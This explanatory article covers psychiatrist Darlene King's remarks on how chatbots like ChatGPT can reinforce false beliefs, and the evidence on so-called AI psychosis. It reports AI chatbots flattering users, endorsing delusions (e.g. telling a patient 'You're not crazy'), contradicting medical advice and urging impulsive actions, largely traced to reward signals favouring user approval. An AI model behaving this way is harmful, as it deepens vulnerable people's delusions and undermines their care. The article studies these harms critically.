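# Darlene King on chatbots, delusions and "AI psychosis"

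## Who is Darlene King, and what is "AI psychosis"?

Darlene King is a psychiatrist in Dallas, Texas, who works on the use of software in mental health care. She teaches and sees patients at UT Southwestern Medical Center, holds an informatics post at Parkland Health, Dallas County's public hospital system, and has chaired the American Psychiatric Association's committee on mental health information technology. Since 2023 she has written and spoken about generative AI, software that produces new text or images on request, and especially about OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. In 2026 she told the medical press that patients bring ChatGPT's answers to their appointments, and that those answers can reinforce what a patient already believes.

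Her remark about reinforcement relates to what newspapers and social media call "AI psychosis", meaning delusions or psychosis that appear or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. The phrase is a popular label, not a diagnosis. Psychiatrists such as John Torous of Harvard Medical School and Keith Sakata of the University of California, San Francisco, discuss it in the press far more often than King does. She speaks as a general psychiatrist who comes across chatbots in routine appointments and knows a good deal about health software.

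### Training and posts

King studied mechanical engineering at the University of Texas at Austin before turning to medicine. According to UT Southwestern Medical Center's clinical profile, *Darlene King, M.D.*, she earned her medical degree at UT Southwestern in 2018, studied biomedical informatics in Houston for a year, and finished her residency, a specialist's supervised hospital training, in 2022. She was chief resident in her last year and founded a technology interest group for her fellow residents. She joined the faculty in 2022.

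She practises general adult psychiatry, including addiction, trauma and women's mental health. The research papers on her profile range from imaging methods for burns to a blood marker of inflammation in depression, and none concerns psychosis. Her comments on false beliefs therefore draw on her clinical work and her knowledge of technology, not on her own research into delusions. She has seen directly how patients use chatbots. She told HCPLive in *Clinicians Encounter Patient Use of AI for Mental Health* (2026) that one patient asked ChatGPT about a medication in front of her, moments after she had offered it.

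King is Parkland's physician informaticist for behavioural health, a doctor who works on the computer systems that clinicians use. She has also served as deputy medical information officer. As an informaticist, she sees what a hospital must settle before it gives software access to patient records, such as who can see the data and who is responsible for errors. Both questions recur in her early writing on ChatGPT.

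King sits on the App Advisor panel of the American Psychiatric Association, the US professional body of psychiatrists. (The American Psychological Association, a separate body also known as the APA, often comments on chatbots too.) The panel helps evaluate mental health apps for phones, and in 2021 King co-wrote a paper on updating the framework behind those evaluations. A general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT fits awkwardly into such a framework because many people use it for emotional support, but OpenAI did not build it as a treatment.

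Accounts of King's most prominent office differ. The clinical profile calls her chair of the "Mental Health Information Technology and Telepsychiatry Committee", but the American Psychiatric Association's own page calls the body the *Committee on Mental Health Information Technology*. A separate committee dealt with telepsychiatry, meaning care at a distance, and the two had worked closely together since 2022, which may explain the merged title. King's committee advised the association's leaders on "asynchronous" technology, tools such as apps that don't require doctor and patient to be present at the same time. Its members drafted position statements, helped respond to proposed laws and wrote guides for other psychiatrists. The association asked members for about three hours a month.

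Sources differ on when King stopped chairing the committee. UT Southwestern Medical Center's academic profile gives her term as 2023 to 2024, but the news agency AFP still called her chair in May 2025. By 2026 HCPLive was introducing her by her faculty post alone, so her remarks from that year are best read as those of an individual clinician. In July 2025 the American Psychiatric Association's trustees approved a larger body, the *Council on Digital Health, Innovation, and Technology*, and decided to close both older committees at the end of the 2026 annual meeting. Torous, who had written with King on apps and on generative AI, chairs the new council, according to the association's *Mental Health Pathfinders*.

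### What she warned of before 2025

King's first known article on the subject, *ChatGPT Not Yet Ready for Clinical Practice*, appeared in Psychiatric News in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. She was responding to colleagues who were already recommending the tool to psychiatrists and students. She acknowledged ChatGPT's "remarkable potential" but raised three objections.

One of King's objections to ChatGPT concerned its training data. Citing a survey of language models, she wrote that 84% of the text came from webpages, including Wikipedia, Reddit posts and spam, and 16% from books and news articles. She added that biases in this material could grow as developers turned it into a product. Her second objection was about privacy. OpenAI collected conversation histories and used them for training unless users opted out, and its policy allowed it to disclose personal data to vendors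 and others. She advised against using ChatGPT for patient documentation until safeguards existed. Her last objection was about accountability, because a system's makers can attribute its mistakes to a normal margin of error even where their own design choices set that margin.

The article does not mention delusions or chatbots that agree too readily with their users. The closest it comes is a comparison with social media, which people adopted quickly, before its effects on mental health were clear. King concluded that the models of the day were not robust enough "to prevent unforeseen harm", but said she would praise the technology once they were. She called for a balance between regulation and innovation.

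Later that year, King, Nanda and colleagues (2023) published a longer piece, the review *An Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Care*, in Current Psychiatry Reports. It explained to psychiatrists how GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, worked and what it might mean for their patients, and offered some first guidance. Its references already included a newspaper report on a Belgian man who died by suicide after exchanges with a chatbot, along with work on misinformation and privacy.

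King also chaired an American Psychiatric Association session that covered data leaks, bias and unreliable output, and urged clinicians to treat AI as an aid, not a replacement. *Darlene Rae King MD*, her page on Doximity, a professional network for doctors, lists articles on AI policy, data security and, in February 2025, AI in academic psychiatry. One of these, Psychiatric News' *Artificial Intelligence at APA and on the Hill*, pointed out in early 2024 that chatbot psychotherapy did not fit existing regulatory pathways. These warnings were sound, but they mostly concerned how psychiatrists and hospitals should use AI. The problems widely reported in 2025 arose when people talked to chatbots at home, often for hours, with no clinician involved.

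### Delusion, psychosis and mania

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. For example, *You're Not Crazy*, a published case report, describes a woman it calls Ms. A, who believed that she could communicate with her dead brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

The word "fixed" is an important part of the definition. Ragy Girgis, a Columbia University psychiatrist who specialises in early psychosis, explains in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* that clinicians place unusual ideas on a spectrum of conviction. A man who suspects his neighbours are spying on him, but concedes he could be wrong, has an unusual idea or at most a weakened form of delusion. If no evidence could change his mind, he has a delusion. Girgis puts the line at 100% conviction and says most people hold a few odd ideas with less conviction than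 that.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, shown by delusions, hallucinations or disorganised thinking. Someone who hears a voice in an empty room and believes a real person is speaking is having a psychotic experience. Psychosis is a state rather than a single illness, and its possible causes include schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, drugs, fever and lack of sleep. Doctors call it new-onset psychosis when the person has never had it before. In someone with an existing illness, the same symptoms count as a relapse or a worsening. Much of the argument over chatbots is about which of the two a given case was.

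Mania, which is typical of bipolar disorder, is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, with little sleep and often grandiose ideas. A manic person might sleep two hours a night for a week without feeling tired, talk too fast for friends to follow, and put all her savings into an invention she is sure will end world hunger.

These states overlap in practice. Ms. A had delusions when she arrived at the hospital, along with common signs of mania: she was agitated, spoke rapidly and jumped from one idea to the next. She left seven days later with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis", and her doctors had not yet ruled out bipolar disorder.

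### What a chatbot does when it answers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. *Are You Ready for Generative AI in Psychiatric Practice?* (Psychiatric News, 2024) gives the example "How are [BLANK] doing today?", where the model assigns high probabilities to "you", "they" and "we". To write a reply, the model takes in the conversation so far, chooses a likely next word or piece of a word, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete.

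Prediction alone produces fluent text that may be of little use. Developers therefore then use human feedback to refine the model's predictions, as Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues explain in a guide for psychiatrists. In preference training, a common version of this, people rate possible answers and developers adjust the model towards those that score well. The model's answers then read like those of an attentive person. But the model usually has only the user's account of their life, and it cannot call a relative to check whether that account is true.

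Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to put agreeing with, flattering or validating the user ahead of accuracy. In an example from Girgis, a user claims to be the Messiah and the chatbot replies, in effect, that he is a special person who may well save the world. The term became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* recounts that the update agreed with users to an exaggerated degree, even when their statements were deeply flawed. OpenAI itself described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable", as quoted in MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis*.

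### Where the label came from

The idea predates the news coverage. In a 2023 editorial for the journal Schizophrenia Bulletin, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked whether chatbots might generate delusions in people already prone to psychosis. He reasoned that chatting with one feels much like talking to a person, even though the user knows no person is there, and that this contradiction could feed delusional thinking. He was offering a hypothesis and did not report any cases. *Chatbot psychosis*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, credits the editorial with first suggesting the term. Østergaard returned to the subject in August 2025, when there was much more to discuss.

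Press reports had begun to accumulate that spring. One of the most widely repeated, from the New York Times, concerned Alexander Taylor, a Florida man with earlier mental health problems. According to Wccftech's *Beware Of AI-Induced Psychosis, Warns Psychiatrist After Seeing 12 Cases* (2025), Taylor was using ChatGPT to write a novel when the conversations turned to whether AI could be sentient. He fell in love with an AI entity called Juliet and later died in an encounter with police. Other people became convinced that they had uncovered hidden truths in physics or mathematics, or that the chatbot was alive and in danger of persecution.

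Researchers started from the same newspapers. According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues examined 17 cases from the media for features of chatbot design that might drive them. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) notes that their paper had not yet passed peer review. Its cases came from articles published between April and June 2025, so the collection shows what kind of story reporters were finding that spring and lacks whatever they left out.

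By August the phrase "AI psychosis" was widespread on social media. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is 'AI psychosis' and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?*, a reprinted Washington Post article, compared it to "brain rot" and "doomscrolling", other terms for new behaviours that caught on online. Ashleigh Golden of Stanford told the Post that the term was not in any diagnostic manual, though she thought the pattern behind it was real and concerning. In December Torous went further, telling Medscape that the field did not yet have a clear definition. The blog Awesome Capital reposted the Medscape article as *AI Psychosis* (2025).

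Professional bodies have still used the term. *Patient-Provider Considerations* (Trainum, 2025), a presentation to the US Food and Drug Administration on behalf of the American Psychiatric Association in November 2025, included a slide on "AI induced psychosis". It quoted the psychiatrist Adrian Preda, who calls the condition "a complex clinical syndrome". That is a description, not a diagnosis, which would need agreed criteria that two doctors could apply to the same patient. Until those criteria are written, patients will continue to receive older diagnoses, as Ms. A did.

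The label also covers more than one kind of case. Girgis distinguishes people with an existing psychotic illness who stop their medication because a chatbot persuaded them to, and people who become more convinced of an unusual idea as a chatbot keeps affirming it. He suspects the first kind is more common, although the press has mostly written about the second. The distinction matters for reading King, whose own anecdotes are about patients in treatment who weigh what a chatbot tells them against their psychiatrist's opinion.

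### King's press comments

King has made few known comments to the press about AI and mental health. Doximity lists three press mentions from 2024, on a depression app, the App Advisor and a conference programme, all before the wave of reports. Her one known comment from 2025 was about AI therapy in general. She appears to have first spoken publicly about AI reinforcing beliefs in April 2026, a year after the stories began.

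- 5 May 2025, AFP, printed in Dawn as *US researchers seek to legitimise AI mental health care* (2025): the promise and the unknowns of AI therapy.
- 30 March 2026, HCPLive, in the video feature *Your Patient's New Therapist Is an AI. Now What?*: the use of ChatGPT as a therapist.
- 14 April 2026, HCPLive, in a video interview: patients who consult ChatGPT about their diagnosis and medication, and the reinforcement of existing beliefs.

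## How does King think a chatbot can strengthen a false belief?

In April 2026, King told HCPLive that people go into ChatGPT with "something you want to hear" and that "it can amplify that". In her account, the user already has the belief and the chatbot strengthens it. She didn't suggest that ChatGPT causes delusions in healthy people, and she said she had not seen AI directly make a patient's symptoms worse.

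King gave the example of a patient who disputed a diagnosis of schizophrenia. ChatGPT "has known me for 2 years", the patient told her, and its answers pointed to a different diagnosis. The patient evidently counted those two years as a qualification, as one might with a family doctor. But ChatGPT had little information beyond what the patient typed. Someone who is certain that the neighbours are listening through the wall will complain about the neighbours rather than describe the certainty as a symptom, so a reply based on that complaint may never mention schizophrenia. A psychiatrist can go over the symptoms face to face and check them against earlier clinical assessments.

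Rejecting a diagnosis isn't in itself a delusion, and psychiatrists sometimes get diagnoses wrong. But a patient who rejects a diagnosis might stop taking medication, as in some of the cases Girgis describes. King did not say whether her patient did.

Amplification can also help. Some patients send King printouts of their ChatGPT conversations, and answers that match her treatment plan can strengthen a patient's confidence in it. In a feature published two weeks earlier, HCPLive reported that she compared AI therapy to mental health advice from a friend, who can give bad advice. The comparison fits the tone of these conversations better than their length, because a chatbot can continue long after a friend would need to stop.

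In a May 2025 AFP story printed by Dawn, an interviewee other than King warned about apps that tell people what they want to hear. King made a similar remark later, but in that story she said that "there are still a lot of questions" about AI in mental health care. None of her known comments deals with mania or with why chatbots agree so readily.

### Why chatbots lean towards agreement

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT update it withdrew that April, partly explains how a chatbot can strengthen a false belief. When OpenAI trains a model, it scores each reply by combining several "reward signals", such as whether the reply is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it.

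In the April update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

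A thumbs-up records whether a reply pleased someone at that moment, but not whether the advice looked wise a month later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from earlier the same week, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Training could therefore produce a flattering chatbot without anyone at OpenAI wanting one.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

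The withdrawn update was an extreme case of a common tendency. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests of seven families of language models in which a user simply stated a wrong answer as an opinion. The models agreed with the user 64% of the time on average, with rates for individual families ranging from 47% to 95%.

### How agreement accumulates

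The user usually supplies the premise. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT why his neighbour is signalling to him with the porch light. He assumes that there are signals, and if ChatGPT offers possible reasons, it treats the signals as real. He can then base his next question on those reasons. Morrin, who led the study of 17 cases reported in the press, told Scientific American that chatbots often mirror and build on users' beliefs with little or no disagreement.

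The model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier agreement with the user. ChatGPT's memory feature can also carry details from one conversation into another, which may be part of what King's patient meant by being "known". OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

In *You're Not Crazy*, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and his colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) argue that a humanlike, agreeable chatbot may draw people away from friends and relatives who would challenge them. King is also concerned about people relying on AI in place of social support. Long sessions can also keep users up at night, and lack of sleep can itself contribute to psychosis or mania.

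Repeated agreement could change a belief quickly, as the following example (not King's) shows. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that she has made a great discovery in physics. She assumes that ChatGPT is four times as likely to agree with her if the discovery is real as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, each agreement then multiplies her odds by four. Five agreements raise them to 1,024 to 19, or a probability of about 98%.

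| Agreements so far | Her belief, if she treats each as four times likelier when she is right | Justified belief, if the chatbot always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 17% | 5% |
| 2 | 46% | 5% |
| 3 | 77% | 5% |
| 4 | 93% | 5% |
| 5 | 98% | 5% |

Her arithmetic is correct, but her assumption about the chatbot is wrong. A chatbot that agrees with everything would have agreed whether or not she had discovered anything, so its agreement is not evidence that she had. Even if it agreed with every true claim and only 80% of false ones, five agreements would justify about 14% confidence that she had made a discovery.

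### Can a careful reasoner avoid the trap?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of reasoning on a computer in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their imaginary user starts out 50% confident that vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, and the surer she is of one side, the more often she voices it. The chatbot then looks at two news items, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot passes on one at random. A sycophantic chatbot passes on whichever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing one if necessary.

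The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. Each item multiplies her odds by 1.5, so she reaches 99% confidence once one side is twelve items ahead. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often she became 99% sure of the falsehood. She almost never did with an impartial chatbot, but she did half the time when every reply was sycophantic. The rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

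A chatbot that made up items at random also misled some users, but the sycophantic one misled more because its errors followed the user's latest opinion and so reinforced one another. The sycophantic chatbot was not designed to spread the falsehood, and it made other users nearly certain of the truth. This fits King's observation that ChatGPT can strengthen a patient's confidence in a sound treatment plan as well as in a mistaken belief.

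Two remedies only partly worked. When the researchers limited the chatbot to true information, false certainty became less common but did not disappear, because selected truths can still mislead. They then simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how much. She did far better and easily spotted very heavy sycophancy. Moderate sycophancy still occasionally misled her, because some of the replies were honest and she had reason to take them seriously.

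Mathematically, if this forewarned user starts at even odds and correctly understands how her source behaves, she will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and his colleagues emphasize how many people even a small rate can affect, quoting OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. They also note that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose cases the New York Times covered, came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

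The simulation shows that someone can become certain of a false belief without thinking carelessly. It leaves out grief, sleeplessness and illness, so it can't predict how many real users will be affected.

### What happens when researchers test real users

Batista and Griffiths tested a similar idea on 557 people recruited online. They argue that when a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's guess and the user treats them as independent evidence, the user grows surer of the guess without getting closer to the truth.

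Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Many people's first guess in such puzzles is too narrow, for example that the numbers go up by two. Seeing 8-10-12 doesn't help them discover the mistake, because it fits both that guess and the real rule. They need a sequence such as 2-8-14, which fits only the real rule. Over three rounds, each participant received sequences from a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, stated a guess and rated their confidence in it.

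When the sequences were random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, which still inflated their confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic instructions did. Participants using a version instructed to make people feel intelligent and correct did slightly better, at 11.8%, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the warm tone. Sessions typically lasted about five minutes and nobody had a stake in the answer, so the results are evidence about the first step towards a false belief but provide little evidence about delusions.

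Personal quarrels are closer to what people discuss with chatbots at home. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read a made-up dilemma and then either a reply that affirmed the user's actions or one that matched what most people would say. In the other, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to Batista and Griffiths, sycophantic replies left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

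The largest of these experiments, however, found that talking to a chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings on average. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a range of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either discussed the choice with a chatbot or decided alone. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, among those who talked to it, the gap between people with opposite leanings shrank by a modest 0.22 standard deviations.

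Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. It probably had a moderating effect because its replies also contained facts and counterarguments that people hadn't considered. Accuracy improved on questions with a right answer. Confidence rose as well, so greater certainty after a chat is not proof of harm. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot even more sycophantic, the moderating effect largely vanished, but people's choices were no more extreme than those of people who had decided alone.

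The studies' findings are compatible if the useful information in a reply can outweigh its flattery. A chatbot can tell an investor something new about risk, but it has much less useful information to give someone who believes a dead relative is sending messages, unless it plainly disagrees. None of the experiments tested this explanation on people with delusions, and it would be unethical to test it by deliberately encouraging a delusion.

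### The comparison with shared delusion

Psychiatrists have long known that two people can share a delusion and reinforce it in each other, a condition called *folie à deux* (French for "madness of two"). Some researchers now describe delusional chatbot conversations in the same terms. The user offers an idea, the chatbot validates it, and the user returns with more conviction. The comparison is imperfect because only the user can be ill. A simpler explanation is that the chatbot merely echoes a delusion that would have grown anyway. People have also built delusions around radio and television, which did not necessarily cause them.

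Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, compared the two explanations using real conversations. Nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots donated their logs, which contained 390,447 messages. A language model labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the chance of another, from the user or the chatbot, and how quickly the effect faded.

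A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which only users influenced chatbots. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's replies. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and it overtook the users' effect after about two turns. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, so once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

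Sycophancy usually gets the most attention, but a chatbot can also sustain a delusion by staying consistent with its own earlier replies, even if the user has stopped pressing for agreement. Training it to respond sensibly to a strange first message would solve only part of the problem, because it also has to recover after a bad reply.

The sample was far from typical, since many donors came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Human raters agreed only moderately about which messages were delusional, and the automatic labels contained errors. The analysis also shows only that one kind of message tended to follow another. A sleepless night, for instance, could produce that pattern by making a user's messages stranger for hours, which could draw stranger replies.

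### Ms. A's two episodes

Pierre and his colleagues at UCSF treated Ms. A, whose case includes the medical history that chat logs lack. She was 26, worked in medicine and understood how language models function. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and a stimulant, but she had never had psychosis or mania. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

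After a stretch on call that left her with what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit", she began using GPT-4o. She asked it mundane questions, but also whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night on the search, giving the chatbot details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy".

At first, ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of traces he had left online and described "digital resurrection tools" that could let her build an AI that sounded like him. As her conviction grew, it replied, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

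She was in a psychiatric hospital within hours. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotic drugs, and her delusions cleared completely. King's description fits this first episode well. Ms. A told the chatbot what she badly wanted to hear, and after some early resistance it repeated the idea in a more convincing form. After reading the logs, Pierre and his colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had contributed to the delusions and was not just their subject.

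The second episode fits less well. After she left hospital, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and asked it for therapy. By then, OpenAI had moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, after sleeping poorly while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital and recovered after restarting the antipsychotic.

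Pierre and his colleagues write that these later delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, and accept that this supports a more coincidental role for chatbots. The change of model doesn't settle whether the chatbot contributed, because her medication and sleep had also changed. Pierre has seen a handful of such patients, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. He prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves the cause open.

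## How strong is the evidence, and how does King describe its limits?

King has said little about the evidence on chatbots and delusions. In May 2025 she mentioned open questions to AFP about AI mental health care in general, not delusions. The story, printed in Dawn, was about therapy apps such as Dartmouth College's Therabot. AFP reported that she wanted more information before judging AI's benefits and risks. She made no other known comment on the evidence that year.

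King told HCPLive in April 2026 that AI can reinforce beliefs but that she had not seen it directly worsen symptoms. These remarks are compatible because a belief can grow stronger while an illness stays the same. For example, the patient who disputed a diagnosis of schizophrenia could become more certain of being right without hearing more voices or sleeping less.

The distinction is less clear when the belief is a delusion. Conviction is part of what makes a belief delusional, so a chatbot that makes a delusional patient more certain has arguably worsened a symptom. The word "directly", which comes from HCPLive's paraphrase, also allows for indirect harm, such as a relapse after a patient stops taking medication.

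### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who argue about "AI psychosis" often have different claims in mind. The most modest is that chatbots reinforce delusions people already have. A stronger claim is that they hasten or worsen illness in people who are vulnerable to it, for example because of family history. The strongest is that they cause psychosis in people with no known risk.

King's remark about amplification supports the claim about reinforcement, although her example was a disputed diagnosis, not a clear delusion. She did not rule out that chatbots worsen illness, and in her known comments she does not address whether they can cause psychosis in healthy people. She told HCPLive that "we really need to study and get some good evidence" on whether AI can be safe in new ways.

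### Do chatbots reinforce existing delusions?

Much of the early evidence came from newspapers, including the 17 cases that Morrin and his colleagues reviewed in their 2025 preprint, *Delusions by design?*. Their later version in The Lancet Psychiatry, *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, covers 20 media-reported cases, according to *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026).

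Sapatkin (2025) recounts in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* that some of the people in the preprint started with everyday tasks and moved on to personal or philosophical questions. They came to believe that they had a spiritual mission, that the AI was sentient or godlike, or that it loved them. The accounts described delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thinking. Morrin and his colleagues conceded that they could not tell who had risk factors beforehand.

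Doctors' reports supply some of the missing history. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic, but six weeks later he had improved little. By then he was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot, whereas before he had spent a few hours on games and social media. His heavy chatbot use therefore followed the psychosis and could not have started it, though it may have hindered his recovery.

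Another patient, a man in his thirties, had a manic episode brought on by drugs. Shah and Morrin (2026) report in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* that the chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. The drugs are a likely explanation for his illness, but they don't explain what the chatbot told him.

These reports, the donated chat logs and Ms. A's case make the claim about reinforcement the best supported of the three. Readers can see in the logs a chatbot endorsing a delusion. Showing that the patient became sicker as a result is harder, because it requires a comparison with similar patients who did not use a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, an August 2026 literature review, therefore concludes that the evidence can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do.

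### Do they hasten or worsen illness?

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident and computational health scientist who helped write up Ms. A's case, calls the link between chatbots and psychosis a "chicken and egg" problem. He told UCSF about a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania, not a cause, and heavy chatbot use could also be a symptom. It could also trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, as lack of sleep or some drugs can. A third possibility is that it makes people who would have fallen ill anyway do so sooner or more severely.

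Heavy chatbot use can also be both a symptom and a cause of mental illness. A woman entering a manic episode might write to a chatbot all night because she no longer feels tired, and the lost sleep might then worsen the mania. She would send more messages as she became more unwell, but a reader couldn't tell from the chat log alone how much the chatbot had contributed.

Chatbot use and the onset of psychosis may also coincide by chance. In Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, the chair of its psychiatry department explains that psychosis often starts after a trigger, such as a strong drug or a breakup, in someone with an underlying vulnerability. The same article cites RAND data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and psychosis often begins at those ages. Many young people would therefore be using a chatbot when they first fell ill even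 if chatbots had no effect.

The most systematic evidence comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They identified 73 patients by looking for words related to AI, keeping only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and reading the notes to discard chance matches.

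They sorted these patients into three groups. In 28 cases, which they labelled "AI psychosis", the notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. Another 17 patients had used AI harmlessly, for example to find recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

| | AI psychosis (28 patients) | Harmless use (17 patients) | Delusions about AI, no documented chatbot use (28 patients) |
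|---|---|---|---|
| First psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 3 (18%) | 8 (29%) |
| Past outpatient treatment | 24 (86%) | 16 (94%) | 22 (79%) |
| Past psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57%) | 14 (82%) | 22 (79%) |

The 61% of patients in a first episode were seeking help for psychotic symptoms for the first time, but most had already received other psychiatric care, so the figure is not evidence that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in a first episode and 11 were not. Even if all 11 had been outpatients before, at least 13 of the 17 must have been too.

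Bergson and colleagues also classified what the chatbot did in each case, using a scheme by John Torous, Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux.

 

In Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), Torous describes four roles a chatbot can play. It is a "catalyst" if it triggers symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis, and an "amplifier" if it worsens existing symptoms. It is a "co-author" if it helps develop a harmful story over time. For example, a chatbot encouraged a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen. It is an "object" if the delusion is about the chatbot itself.

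The Vanderbilt raters counted 18 amplifiers, six objects, three catalysts and no co-authors, and could not classify one case, so at least 14 of the 17 first episodes were not classed as catalysts. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable to chatbots that worsen symptoms. That is plausible, but clinicians may also ask more questions at a first presentation and so record more chatbot use.

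The study can't settle whether chatbots worsen illness, because it relied on clinicians' notes and had no chat logs. The raters agreed on about 86% of the groupings and 83% of the roles, using a scheme that nobody had clinically validated. All the patients came from one medical centre. The results are more consistent with chatbots worsening existing or emerging illness than with chatbots creating it.

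### Can a chatbot cause psychosis on its own?

Torous told Hart (2025), in *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis*, that he did not expect a chatbot to induce psychosis in someone without genetic, social or other risk factors. When news coverage grew, he expected a wave of such patients at his clinic, but it never came. By April 2026 he was describing cases in which a chatbot acts as a catalyst as very rare. Sarma takes a similar view in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, but adds that "we don't know for sure".

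Torous also points out that people may not know they are at risk, which makes his view hard to test. Whenever an apparently healthy person becomes psychotic after using a chatbot, a sceptic can suggest a hidden vulnerability, and doctors have no test that could rule one out.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, takes the opposing view that the danger is not limited to people already at risk. Morrin answered, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, that emergency departments would have seen a surge of patients if chatbots were causing psychosis in people who were not already at risk. His argument counts against a large effect, but a small one could easily go unnoticed among the people who develop psychosis every year for other reasons.

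The strongest single case for the opposing view comes from Denmark. In his 2023 editorial, Østergaard imagined a patient who stays up all night with a chatbot, devises a plan to save the planet and emails it to Al Gore. In August 2026, Østergaard and a colleague described a real man in his twenties who had contacted several politicians with ideas he had developed with ChatGPT. The man had no personal or family history of mental illness.

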